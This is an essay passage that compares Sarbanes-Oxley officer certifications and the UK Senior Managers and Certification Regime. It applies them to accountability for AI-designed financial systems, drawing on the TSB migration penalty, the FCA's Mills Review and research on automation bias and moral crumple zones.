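The two officers who vouch for a company's accounts and controls often rely on sub-certifications signed by lower-level employees. Neither the act nor the SEC's rules require this, according to *One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022). In *SOX 302 Certifications* (2007), the lawyer Robert Zito called the practice a creation of lawyers, accountants and consultants.

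Consider a company that makes water pumps at twelve plants, in four divisions. On 31 March, the accountant at one plant counts 8,400 pumps in the warehouse. At $500 each, she records stock worth $4.2 million and signs for the figure, which then passes through four more signers:

| Signer | Knows at first hand | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plant accountant | There are 8,400 pumps in the warehouse | Each pump cost $500, and customers will buy them |
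| Division controller | How the totals for three plants compare with last quarter's, and what the plants said about any jumps | The counts at each plant |
| Corporate controller | How the four divisions' figures add up, and which accounting rules the company applied | The divisions' figures and explanations |
| Chief financial officer | The largest estimates, and what the auditors said about them | Staff have reported every serious weakness |
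| Chief executive | The report itself, the finance chief's answers and the state of the business | Almost every number |

Suppose the plant had built 2,000 of those pumps to an unusual size for a customer who cancelled in February. The sales director knows this, but nobody asked the sales director to sign anything. Even if all five signers are honest and careful within their own areas, the accounts may overstate the value of the stock by up to $1 million. The gas company in the Merrimack Valley had also left out the people who knew most.

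FindLaw's guide recommends fitting each statement to what the signer personally knows, and suggests that specific facts may be more useful than general conclusions. A statement from the sales director listing every cancelled order would have exposed the problem. Five declarations that the accounts are fair did not expose it, and more signatures from the same five people would not help.

The practice spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a 2003 survey of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials. More than two-thirds had to certify the information they provided, most often account balances and particular disclosures. Some respondents worked for private companies, so the practice had reached firms beyond those the act was aimed at. But the survey covered only finance officials, so it does not show how many sales directors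 or plant managers signed, and it did not measure how carefully anyone checked before signing.

Sub-certification also protects senior executives. To convict an executive under section 906, the government must prove that he knew the report was wrong, and Lynn points out that this is harder if his subordinates had all certified that it was right. More specific statements protect the executive better and also serve investors, who want accurate information. Yet an executive may collect the statements mainly for his own defence, and Lynn advises companies to ask whether employees treat signing as a formality. FindLaw's guide warns that responsibility could end up lower in the company, or with no one identifiable.

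Legal responsibility under section 302 falls only on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and Zito doubted that either could escape liability by pointing to subordinates' signatures. A plant accountant who signs carelessly risks her job more than a penalty under the act. Her most useful power may be refusing to sign. That would warn the officers that something is wrong, and an officer who then signed anyway would find it hard to plead ignorance. Lynn recommends planning for such refusals.

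A chain of sub-certifications doesn't work if the people running it are committing the fraud. The SEC alleged that senior executives at Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, exploited a loophole in Medicare's extra payments for exceptionally sick patients to meet earnings targets. Gross revenues rose 118% while actual costs rose only 16.5%. The accused executives had signed sub-certifications, and Zito concluded that these and the company's other procedures had prevented nothing. Tenet paid $10 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The case shows a limit of controls in general more than a flaw specific to sub-certification, since the signers allegedly already knew what they would have learned from honest sub-certifications.

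### Do the words "based on my knowledge" reward ignorance?

Imagine two chief executives at rival pump makers whose accounts each count $1 million of unsellable stock as sellable. The first asks the sales director about cancelled orders, learns the truth and must correct the accounts or commit a crime by signing them. The second signs without asking, and so avoids the legal problem that the first created for herself by asking.

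This is a good reason to punish recklessness as well as knowing falsehood. The 2003 law review comment argued that a recklessness standard would make company information more accurate, lower the overall cost of obtaining it and restore investors' confidence. An officer who ignored an obvious warning could then be punished even without knowing about the underlying problem. An earlier version of the criminal provision included recklessness, which Biden said meant that the signer "should have known" of the falsehood. That description is closer to negligence, which may help explain why business groups objected.

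Defenders of the existing law can reply that clause 4 already deals with the executive who doesn't ask questions. The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify clauses 2 and 3, which concern the contents of the report, but not clause 4. An officer may be honestly mistaken about the stock in an Ohio warehouse, but he can hardly be mistaken about whether he evaluated the controls in the past 90 days. If he didn't evaluate them, he knows that this part of his certification is false.

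The reply holds for an officer who did nothing, but it is weaker for one who held a one-hour meeting, heard that everything was fine and called the meeting an evaluation. It is also weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, because the section 906 statement leaves out the controls. A prosecutor could argue that a report containing a false statement about controls does not "fully comply" with the law, but a recklessness standard would offer a more direct route.

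Courts have let the knowledge qualifier limit liability for certifications. AmTrust, an insurer, recorded most of its revenue from extended warranties at the time of sale, and later conceded that it should have spread the revenue over the life of each contract. In *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity Pension Funds v AmTrust Fin Servs Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let investors sue over the warranty figures but not over the officers' certifications of the same accounts. The judges treated the certifications as opinions, partly because the officers had based them on their knowledge, and investors cannot sue over an honest opinion merely because it proves wrong.

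Even an opinion implies that the speaker made a meaningful inquiry. But Jenkins (2023), summarising an earlier version of the ruling in *Securities Litigation*, reports that the investors had no facts showing that the officers had failed to inquire, except that the certifications turned out to be wrong. Outsiders would rarely have such facts, because the evidence of what an officer asked is inside the company.

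Recklessness can already make an officer liable in private fraud suits, but investors have to show it. Zito describes a 2006 appeal ruling that a false certification suggests severe recklessness only if the signer should have suspected a problem because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags". In another case that year, a judge accepted that the act made it somewhat easier to infer recklessness from an officer's "head-in-the-sand" behaviour, but dismissed the suit because the investors had not alleged enough specific facts.

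The SEC can demand documents, so it has a better chance of finding out what an officer did. In *SEC v. Jensen*, another federal appeals court held that officers may not sign without "a sufficient basis to believe" that the certification is accurate, JD Supra reported. The majority did not decide what state of mind the SEC must prove, but a concurring judge would have required knowledge or at least recklessness.

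The qualifier therefore rightly protects an officer who inquired and missed something, but in private suits it can also protect one who barely inquired. The law pushes officers to set up ways for bad news to reach them, but it gives them much less reason to ask about things nobody has reported, such as whether anyone has cancelled an order.

### What a chief technology officer could certify

The bank's chief technology officer could sign a version of all six clauses for its AI-written payment system. She would certify that she had read the release report, that to her knowledge it was accurate, and that it fairly presented the test results, including the failures. She would take responsibility for the tests, the £10,000 approval limit and the nightly comparison, and would disclose their weaknesses and any recent changes to them. The bank could easily adopt the fixed wording and the ban on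 signing by proxy, and could apply section 304 by making her repay her bonus after a serious failure.

Sarbanes-Oxley's quarterly timetable would not suit a system that AI agents alter many times a day. Accounts describe a period that has ended, so they don't change while people check them, but such a system could be substantially different 90 days after an evaluation. The officer would need to certify the process for approving changes, or sign again whenever a control changed.

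The bottom of the chain is a bigger problem. The chief executive of the pump company can rely on control understanding partly because an accountant in Ohio has seen the pumps. If AI wrote the payment system, the engineer who signs the lowest sub-certification may know firsthand only that the tests passed. Nobody may know that the system deletes payment numbers after 24 hours, or why that matters. Adding managers above the engineer would not supply that knowledge, so the bank would need somebody to study the design before anyone signed.

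Accountants also have agreed standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board publishes a code of accounting principles, and AmTrust's investors could point to the rule on warranty revenue that the company had broken. A chief technology officer has no rulebook of comparable authority for deciding whether a report "fairly presents" the safety of an AI-designed system. She could truthfully say that the system passed a million simulated payments, even if none of them included a 30-hour outage. Without a standard for which tests are enough, it would be hard to show that her certification was false.

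An outside auditor checks a public company's annual accounts and can often compare them with records that the company does not control. Parmalat, an Italian food company, claimed to have $4.9 billion in a bank account that did not exist. Lacey and colleagues write that the fraud was discovered after an Italian rule forced the company to change its auditor. A bank can confirm whether an account exists, but there is often no independent record of how a new payment system should behave in every situation.

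An auditor is also of little use if it checks its own work. The Senate committee cited Superior Bank in Illinois, whose accounting firm approved a valuation of risky assets based on a method the firm had supplied as a consultant. The valuation was too high, and the bank failed. Congress then barred auditors from designing their clients' financial information systems, among other services. A chief technology officer who had one AI model write the payment system and the same model review it would recreate the conflict of interest that Congress had tried to remove.

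## The view that someone must answer for every area: the UK Senior Managers Regime

Sarbanes-Oxley makes two people at each company vouch for its controls, and usually neither of them runs its computer systems. British lawmakers were worried about the executives such a rule leaves out. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), a bank must name someone to answer for each important part of the business, including its technology, even if that person never signs anything.

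### The Orient Express defence

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders at several banks rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The commission also examined the bank failures of 2008. Bankers kept telling it that no one person was to blame because many people had been involved. The commission named this excuse after Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, in which a dozen people stab the victim.

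In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission wrote that senior executives had avoided looking at problems because they knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see. Those who could not claim ignorance said everyone had been party to the decision. The bank HBOS, which took about £20 billion of public money, had collapsed five years earlier, and the regulator had fined only one of its executives.

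Enron executives pleaded ignorance, but an executive who admits knowing all the facts can still try to avoid blame by saying the decision was collective. Suppose eleven executives approve a risky change to a bank's computers. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the other ten agreed, that the head of risk did not object and that the change would have gone ahead without their vote.

The old rules made the excuse easier to use. Regulators vetted senior people before they took up their posts, but banks did not have to keep a clear record of who was responsible for what, so investigators had to work it out years later from minutes and emails. The commission wanted banks to record these responsibilities in advance.

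### Who answers for what

The regime began on 7 March 2016 for banks, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

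At the bank with the AI-written payment system, the chief operations officer would hold a "senior management function", one of a list of top posts that nobody may take up without a regulator's approval. Her statement of responsibilities sets out what she answers for. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how all the managers' statements fit together and how the bank makes decisions. If no statement covers software bought from outside, the map should reveal that gap before a failure occurs.

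TSB's documents show how specifically responsibility can be assigned. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the statement for Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, made him responsible for designing and managing the bank's move to a new computer system. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause "operational instability". After the move went wrong, it would have been hard for him to argue that everyone shared responsibility for it.

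The bank, rather than the regulators, approves the next layer of staff. At least once a year, it must certify that employees who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. These employees include the person who approves the use of a trading algorithm or a change to one, a task close to signing off on software.

Conduct rules require nearly all staff to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers are subject to further rules, including one on delegating only to suitable people and overseeing their work. Another, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements.

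Finally, senior managers have a statutory duty. A regulator can penalise a manager if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The duty is continuous and requires no signature on any particular product. This avoids the problem with quarterly certificates, since the manager answers for every later version of a system as well as the one at launch. But the law also sets no specific time when she must stop and examine the system. Firms often schedule such reviews themselves, partly so that managers can later prove they took care.

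### What makes a step reasonable

The test is what the manager did with the information she had or should have sought, so a bad outcome alone is not enough to penalize her. In 2012, under older rules with a similar test, a tribunal cleared John Pottage, who had run the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The regulator of the time had tried to fine him £100,000, arguing that he should have ordered a thorough review of the business's controls sooner after he took over. The controls turned out to have serious flaws, but the tribunal found that Pottage had responded reasonably to the problems as they emerged.

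The FCA's conduct rulebook gives examples of managers who fall short. One allows transactions without understanding the risks well enough. Another accepts an implausible explanation from a subordinate without testing it, and a third fails to get an independent expert's opinion when the matter calls for one. These examples are older than today's AI, but a manager could easily make all three mistakes with an AI system.

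### The burden of proof

The commission had wanted a tougher rule, and Parliament enacted one in 2013. Under it, a regulator would have had to show only that the bank had broken a rule in the manager's area. The manager would then have had to prove that she had taken reasonable steps.

The Treasury abandoned this plan in October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start. It had decided to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other firms and argued that the presumption would be disproportionate for small ones, such as a mortgage broker with four employees. Lawyers had also warned that managers might challenge the reversed burden of proof as a breach of their right to a fair hearing. Opponents in Parliament called the retreat a concession to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, thought the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

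It could make more difference for AI-designed systems. If a bank's AI wrongly froze 3,000 accounts and neither the bank nor the regulator could work out why, that uncertainty would have counted against the manager under the 2013 plan, giving her a strong reason to avoid systems nobody on her staff could explain. Under the present law, the regulator has to identify a step she should have taken and didn't. The less anyone understands the system, the harder that becomes, unless the regulator can argue that using a system nobody understood was itself unreasonable.

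### What TSB's technology chief was told

The case against Abarca shows in detail what a regulator expected from a manager who depended on somebody else's software. Lloyds, TSB's former owner, ran the computers that held the accounts of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, and that December TSB decided to move to a new British version of Sabadell's platform. SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, would design, build, test and operate it. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish company before he joined TSB.

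SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. TSB had moved a few services ahead of the rest, including its mobile app and cash machines, and some failed because of defects that testing had missed. In October 2017, the chief risk officer reported to the board a concern that TSB still could not see all the risks in the service SABIS would provide. By February 2018, SABIS had still not finished its system for managing its suppliers.

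The decisive events took place in less than three weeks of April 2018:

- **4 April:** SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready.
- **5 April:** SABIS wrote to Abarca that three of the four had confirmed and that it expected no problem with the last. A few tests would finish "in the next week or so", and SABIS felt comfortable that they would give no cause for concern.
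- **10 April:** The fourth confirmation arrived. On the same day, TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, which was to have another company run a copy of the Lloyds platform.
- **12 April:** TSB gave up the fallback.
- **17 April:** The remaining tests finished, and Abarca gave the board a written attestation.
- **18 April:** The board received a memorandum of 972 pages recommending that the move go ahead.
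- **20–22 April:** TSB moved its customers to the new platform.

Every executive who ran a business function had to attest that it was ready. The attestations were worded identically, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph telling the board that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed" its obligations by the date of the move. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter. TSB had filed it in a virtual data room, but nobody put it in the board's papers, so the directors could not see from those papers how tentative SABIS's confirmation was.

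The PRA objected that SABIS and its suppliers had partly expressed good intentions and expectations, and had not simply reported what they had finished. All but one of the confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. From the PRA's findings, one can reconstruct what Abarca should have asked SABIS:

- Which tests have you completed, and which do you only expect to pass?
- Did you challenge your suppliers' confirmations, or just collect them?
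- How do you test and monitor those suppliers?
- Given the trouble with the services that have already moved, can you cope with the rest?
- Will you write again, with the final results, before the board decides?

Nobody needs to read code to ask these questions. The technical faults lay mostly in how SABIS and its suppliers had configured and coded the platform, and in its capacity. The PRA penalised Abarca for not finding out whether the people responsible for spotting these faults had done their job, rather than for missing the faults himself. That is a failure of control understanding. Abarca had previously headed SABIS, which suggests that technical knowledge alone would not have been enough. The PRA traced TSB's own breach to undue reliance on SABIS as a company in the same group, and Abarca may have found it especially easy to trust a company he used to run.

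The failure affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. The PRA set Abarca's penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his income of about £777,000 in the previous tax year. A discount for settling reduced the penalty to roughly five and a half weeks' income.

In Abarca's favour, he had been instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB never meant to migrate before they were ready. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB also had a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. Because he settled, no tribunal tested whether another competent technology chief would also have relied on the letter. The PRA's view of what was reasonable is therefore good evidence of what it will demand, but weaker evidence of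 what it could prove against a manager who fought the case. The PRA based the penalty on Conduct Rule 2 rather than the statutory duty, although both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps.

### When the letter comes from an AI supplier

An AI supplier might write to a bank that it has tested its model extensively and is confident the model can handle disputed payments. A senior manager who only tells her board that the supplier is confident would be repeating Abarca's mistake. Following the PRA's reasoning, she would ask which version the supplier tested and whether the bank will get that version. She would also ask what the model got wrong, whether any of the tests resembled the bank's own disputes, and whether the results will still apply after the supplier updates the model next month. The PRA holds that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities.

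The FCA has the same worry and warned in October 2026 of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

An AI supplier may be harder to question than SABIS was. TSB and SABIS belonged to the same group, and SABIS was building a platform specially for TSB. A bank that buys access to a general-purpose model is one customer among thousands, and the supplier may decline to answer its questions. The manager could then run her own tests, limit the model to low-risk work or refuse to buy it. If she buys it anyway and records that the supplier would not cooperate, that record will mainly be evidence against her.

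Honest and complete answers may also not be enough. Abarca's questions would reveal an unfinished test, but not a missing test that nobody had thought of, such as one for the 30-hour outage in the bank payment system case.

The regime generally does not cover the people at the supplier who might think of such a test. It applies to managers of authorised financial firms, and most AI companies are not authorised. The Treasury can designate a very important supplier as a "critical third party", which lets the regulators oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. The bank would keep its own responsibilities, so its manager would still have to answer for her part.

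### From operator to observer

In late 2025, Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the FCA, began a review for its board of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published in July, distinguishes five roles that a human can have when working with AI, and judges how well the senior managers' rules work for each:

| Human role | What the AI does | How well the rules work |
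|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Effectively |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one, and the person decides | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | Prepares actions, and the person authorises the key steps | With increasing complexity, because oversight gets harder |
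| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits while the person monitors | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

Mills considers accountability clear even in the last two roles, in the sense that a statement of responsibilities still names somebody. But it becomes harder for the manager to exercise control and to prove that she did. Mills also says the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice for what an AI decides.

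Suppose a bank's AI proposes to close 600 suspicious accounts a day, and one employee has to approve each closure. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 48 seconds per account. The senior manager, two levels up, sees none of them. Whether she took reasonable steps would depend on how she set up the work: whether she hired enough reviewers, gave them the information they needed and had someone recheck a sample of their decisions. If the bank then lets the AI close accounts by itself, she could defend herself only by showing that the limits she approved for it were sensible and that somebody responded to the alarms meant to flag problems.

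These judgements, which Mills based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, show where informed people expect trouble more than where it has already occurred. No firm asked for a change to the basic model of accountability. This suggests the model is practical, but firms would also be slow to ask for a stricter one.

Mills sees an advantage in personal liability because a firm in a technological arms race might treat fines as a cost of growing fast, while its managers may be less willing to do so when the penalty falls on them. This supports the idea that personal sign-off could slow firms down together. Some ambitious managers would still risk a fine of five and a half weeks' pay, though a ban or a ruined reputation would be harder for them to accept.

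The strain could ease if future models become less opaque or if tools for checking them improve, and Mills thinks both are possible. In the meantime, the review recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps when AI acts with more autonomy, and that firms keep testing systems after they go into use. A single check before launch gives little evidence of how a model will behave if it changes afterwards.

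### How much must the manager understand?

Firms and their lawyers had been asking this question for some time. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported in January 2026 that legal experts wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. The same month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to explain how existing rules protect consumers when firms use AI, and how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that could cause harm.

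The FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October. The regulator says it drew them from supervision, discussions with industry and its own programmes for testing AI. The publication covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carried an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The lawyers expected closer supervision, so they advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence. On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on AI that takes actions as well as giving answers. It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

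David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in a November article, "AI exposes senior management accountability gap", that the October publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*).

The British rules lean towards making managers understand the controls on an AI system rather than its design, but they require somewhat more than a list of controls. The statute and the conduct rules require managers to take reasonable steps and do not mention design. Mills says managers exercise their accountability through "systems, controls and oversight", and wants firms to show how their controls operate and how they detect a system that goes outside its limits. A manager could do all of this without being able to explain how the AI works.

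However, the FCA's conduct rulebook expects managers to understand risks, and HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) interprets the regime as requiring some understanding of AI systems as well as controls. Understanding a risk can require understanding part of the design. The payment system might pay twice after a long outage because it deletes payment numbers after 24 hours, and nobody can understand that risk without knowing about the deletion. The chief operations officer need not have found the problem herself, but it would be reasonable to expect her to have asked who at the bank knew the system well enough to find it, and to worry if nobody did.

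HCR Law also reports the main complaint, that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that senior managers can reasonably be expected to understand them. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because very few managers fully understand the software they already answer for, and Abarca's case suggests that regulators will not punish them for that alone. The two sides disagree about how much a manager must understand, and no regulator has publicly specified this.

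The regulators do not want rules specific to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they think the existing rules on senior managers, consumers, outsourcing and models already cover it, though they accept that firms need more clarity about how those rules apply. A good argument for keeping the test general is that a checklist written for the AI of early 2025 would have barely covered agents that act for hours without supervision, yet a manager who had ticked every box would have had a strong defence. Under a general test, she has to keep asking what a sensible person in her job would do now.

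The drawback is that an honest manager cannot tell in advance how much she must do. She may refuse a useful system, or commission reports mainly to protect herself. Mills expects that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make firms more confident about using more autonomous AI. Examples of good practice are a compromise, since they show what the FCA approved of elsewhere without setting a minimum for every manager. The lobby group TheCityUK asked for clarity on particular uses of AI, especially those that involve long supply chains and unregulated technology companies, but its members were divided. Some wanted worked scenarios, while others thought any clarification should respond to clearly defined problems.

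### One manager for AI, or all of them?

The regime works best when a failure falls in one person's area, but a single AI model can be used across several. A bank might use the same model to answer customers, assess loans, detect fraud and write its software. If the model has a flaw, four senior managers may each be responsible for part of the problem, and each could point out that the other three were using it too, which comes close to the Orient Express defence.

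One solution is to make a single senior manager responsible for AI. The FCA has consulted on requiring firms to do this, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. It also asked about adding AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or just giving guidance on reasonable steps. Most respondents to the regulators' discussion paper opposed a separate responsibility for AI, according to the regulators' 2023 summary of the responses.

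A manager responsible for AI could build expertise and would be the obvious person to question a supplier. But she would not run the loans business, and might not know that its staff had started accepting every recommendation the model made. The head of lending would also have an excuse to stop paying attention.

Under the current rules, the head of lending has no such excuse. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT or risk, and that all of them should expect to answer for the AI in their own areas. Several people can therefore be liable for the same failure. This removes the advantage of sharing responsibility with others, but it does not ensure that any of them understands the whole model. The bank would have to assign that job to someone and record it in the responsibilities map.

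### Halving the burden

While MPs were asking for more guidance on AI, the government was trying to reduce the regime's burden on firms. In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators proposed reforms that aimed to halve that burden, and a first round of changes followed in April 2026.

Much of the 2025 package concerned paperwork and delays. Under the old rules, if a senior manager left unexpectedly, the firm could use a stand-in without approval for only 12 weeks, which was often too short for the regulators to approve a successor. The regulators proposed giving firms the 12 weeks to submit an application and letting the stand-in stay until the regulators made a decision. They also proposed letting firms submit changes to statements of responsibilities together every six months, instead of each time something changed.

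These changes need not weaken accountability, because the proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps and firms would still have to keep their own records up to date. But within six months, a bank could move its fraud checks from human reviewers to an AI agent, change which manager oversees them and suffer a serious failure, all before the regulator received the new statement. An investigator would then depend on the bank's own record of who was in charge, and would want to know when the bank wrote it.

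The Treasury's longer-term plans go further. It proposed to cut the number of posts that need a regulator's advance approval, and to remove the certification of other staff from statute so that the regulators could replace it with simpler rules. Certification covers many of the people who work closest to the software, including those who approve trading algorithms. They are more likely than a senior manager to know how a system works, and the reforms could give firms more freedom in how they check that knowledge.

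## The view that signatures produce rubber stamps and scapegoats

The engineer's seal, the officer certification and the SM&CR are all based on the idea that people examine a system more carefully when they must answer for it by name. Sceptics give three reasons to doubt this, and a defender of sign-off needs a different reply to each. The named person may have too little control over the system to deserve the blame, people may be unable to do the checking that the rules require, and a frightened signer may collect documents instead of learning how the system works.

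### Blame for the person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly end up protecting the technology's reputation. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about a troublesome pipe and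 kept the reactor running.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to a crew who had spent much of their careers monitoring autopilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

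In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features did not work while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while the company settled with the victim's family.

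These cases count against sign-off only if people look for someone to blame after an accident, they usually choose whoever was closest to the machine, and a signer would be as powerless as the operators were. A defender of sign-off would deny that signers are powerless. The safety driver had seconds to react and no say in how Uber set up the brakes, but an engineer can study a drawing for weeks and then refuse to seal it. The British regime also makes someone more senior responsible. If a named Uber executive had been answerable for the decision about the brakes, it would have been harder to blame the driver alone.

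The sceptic can reply that some signers have little real power to refuse. Suppose a release manager must approve 40 AI-written changes by five o'clock, and three colleagues could sign in her place. She might refuse one change, but if she refused 30 she would probably lose the job of approving them. If a change she signed then failed, she would take the blame for something she had little power to stop.

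Elish's evidence shows that this can happen, but it is weaker on how often. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and she writes about how Americans perceive blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them, so a slower inquiry may protect operators better.

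### Checks that people cannot carry out

The second argument is that people may be unable to oversee algorithms well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that an official be able to override the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the algorithm and does not depend on it. All of them assume that people can provide this oversight, and Green found that most research suggests they can't.

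Police officers in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms' pretrial release recommendations, mostly to detain more people. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The problem is partly in the task itself, since an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Htin gives the example of a hospital AI that finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no doctor can see, so a doctor cannot check its findings just by looking at the scan.

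Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate. The court relied on the judge's discretion instead of deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

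Applied to AI-designed systems, the argument has two premises: people cannot reliably find faults in the work of a machine that outperforms them, and regulators will permit riskier systems because somebody has signed. Defenders of sign-off can more easily dispute the first. Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. A judge who sees a risk score has nothing to test it against that day, whereas an engineer can spend a week checking an AI-designed truss. Similarly, a signer at the bank could simulate a 30-hour outage even if they couldn't write a better payment system than the AI did.

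Green's evidence applies much more directly when signers approve a stream of mostly correct outputs, with a minute or two for each. Lawyers, for example, have personally signed court filings containing citations that an AI invented. The evidence doesn't settle whether a personal penalty would make overseers more careful, a question psychologists have studied in separate experiments on accountability.

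Green also concedes that nobody knows how far better design could improve oversight. People seem to do better when they have to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it. A regulator could adapt this to sign-off by testing the signers. The bank could plant 20 known faults in a copy of the payment system and count how many its reviewers found. If they found only three, the regulator would know that their signatures gave little assurance.

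### Paper as a defence

The third argument is that liability gives signers the wrong incentive even when they have both the power and the ability to check. Years after a launch, an investigator cannot observe what the signer understood at the time and has to rely largely on records. Records are usually cheaper to produce than understanding, so a signer who fears punishment will spend money on records.

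Suppose the bank's chief operations officer has £200,000 to spend before the payment system goes live. She could have two engineers study the code for several months, and they might discover that it deletes payment numbers after 24 hours. Or she could buy a 300-page report from a consultancy confirming that the bank followed a recognised process for managing AI risk. The report would look good in a later investigation, but the engineers' notes might look worse because they would list every doubt she had heard about and accepted.

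Some rules would strengthen this incentive. Htin proposes that when an AI causes harm nobody can explain, courts should presume the developer was negligent unless it can produce documents showing it followed a recognised standard, such as the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. Htin reports that Texas already protects developers who comply with that framework. Such rules push careless firms to do some risk management and help honest firms learn what the law expects, but a cynical signer can also use them to work out which documents to buy.

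A defender of sign-off would argue that documents alone do not satisfy an investigator. TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum, and regulators still fined both the bank and its technology chief. An investigator can also question the signer in person, as American engineering boards can. But this deters signers from buying documents instead of understanding the system only if they expect to be questioned, and most systems never fail badly enough for that to happen.

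### What the Nimrod's signers had read

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. Three design changes between about 1969 and 1989 had created the danger.

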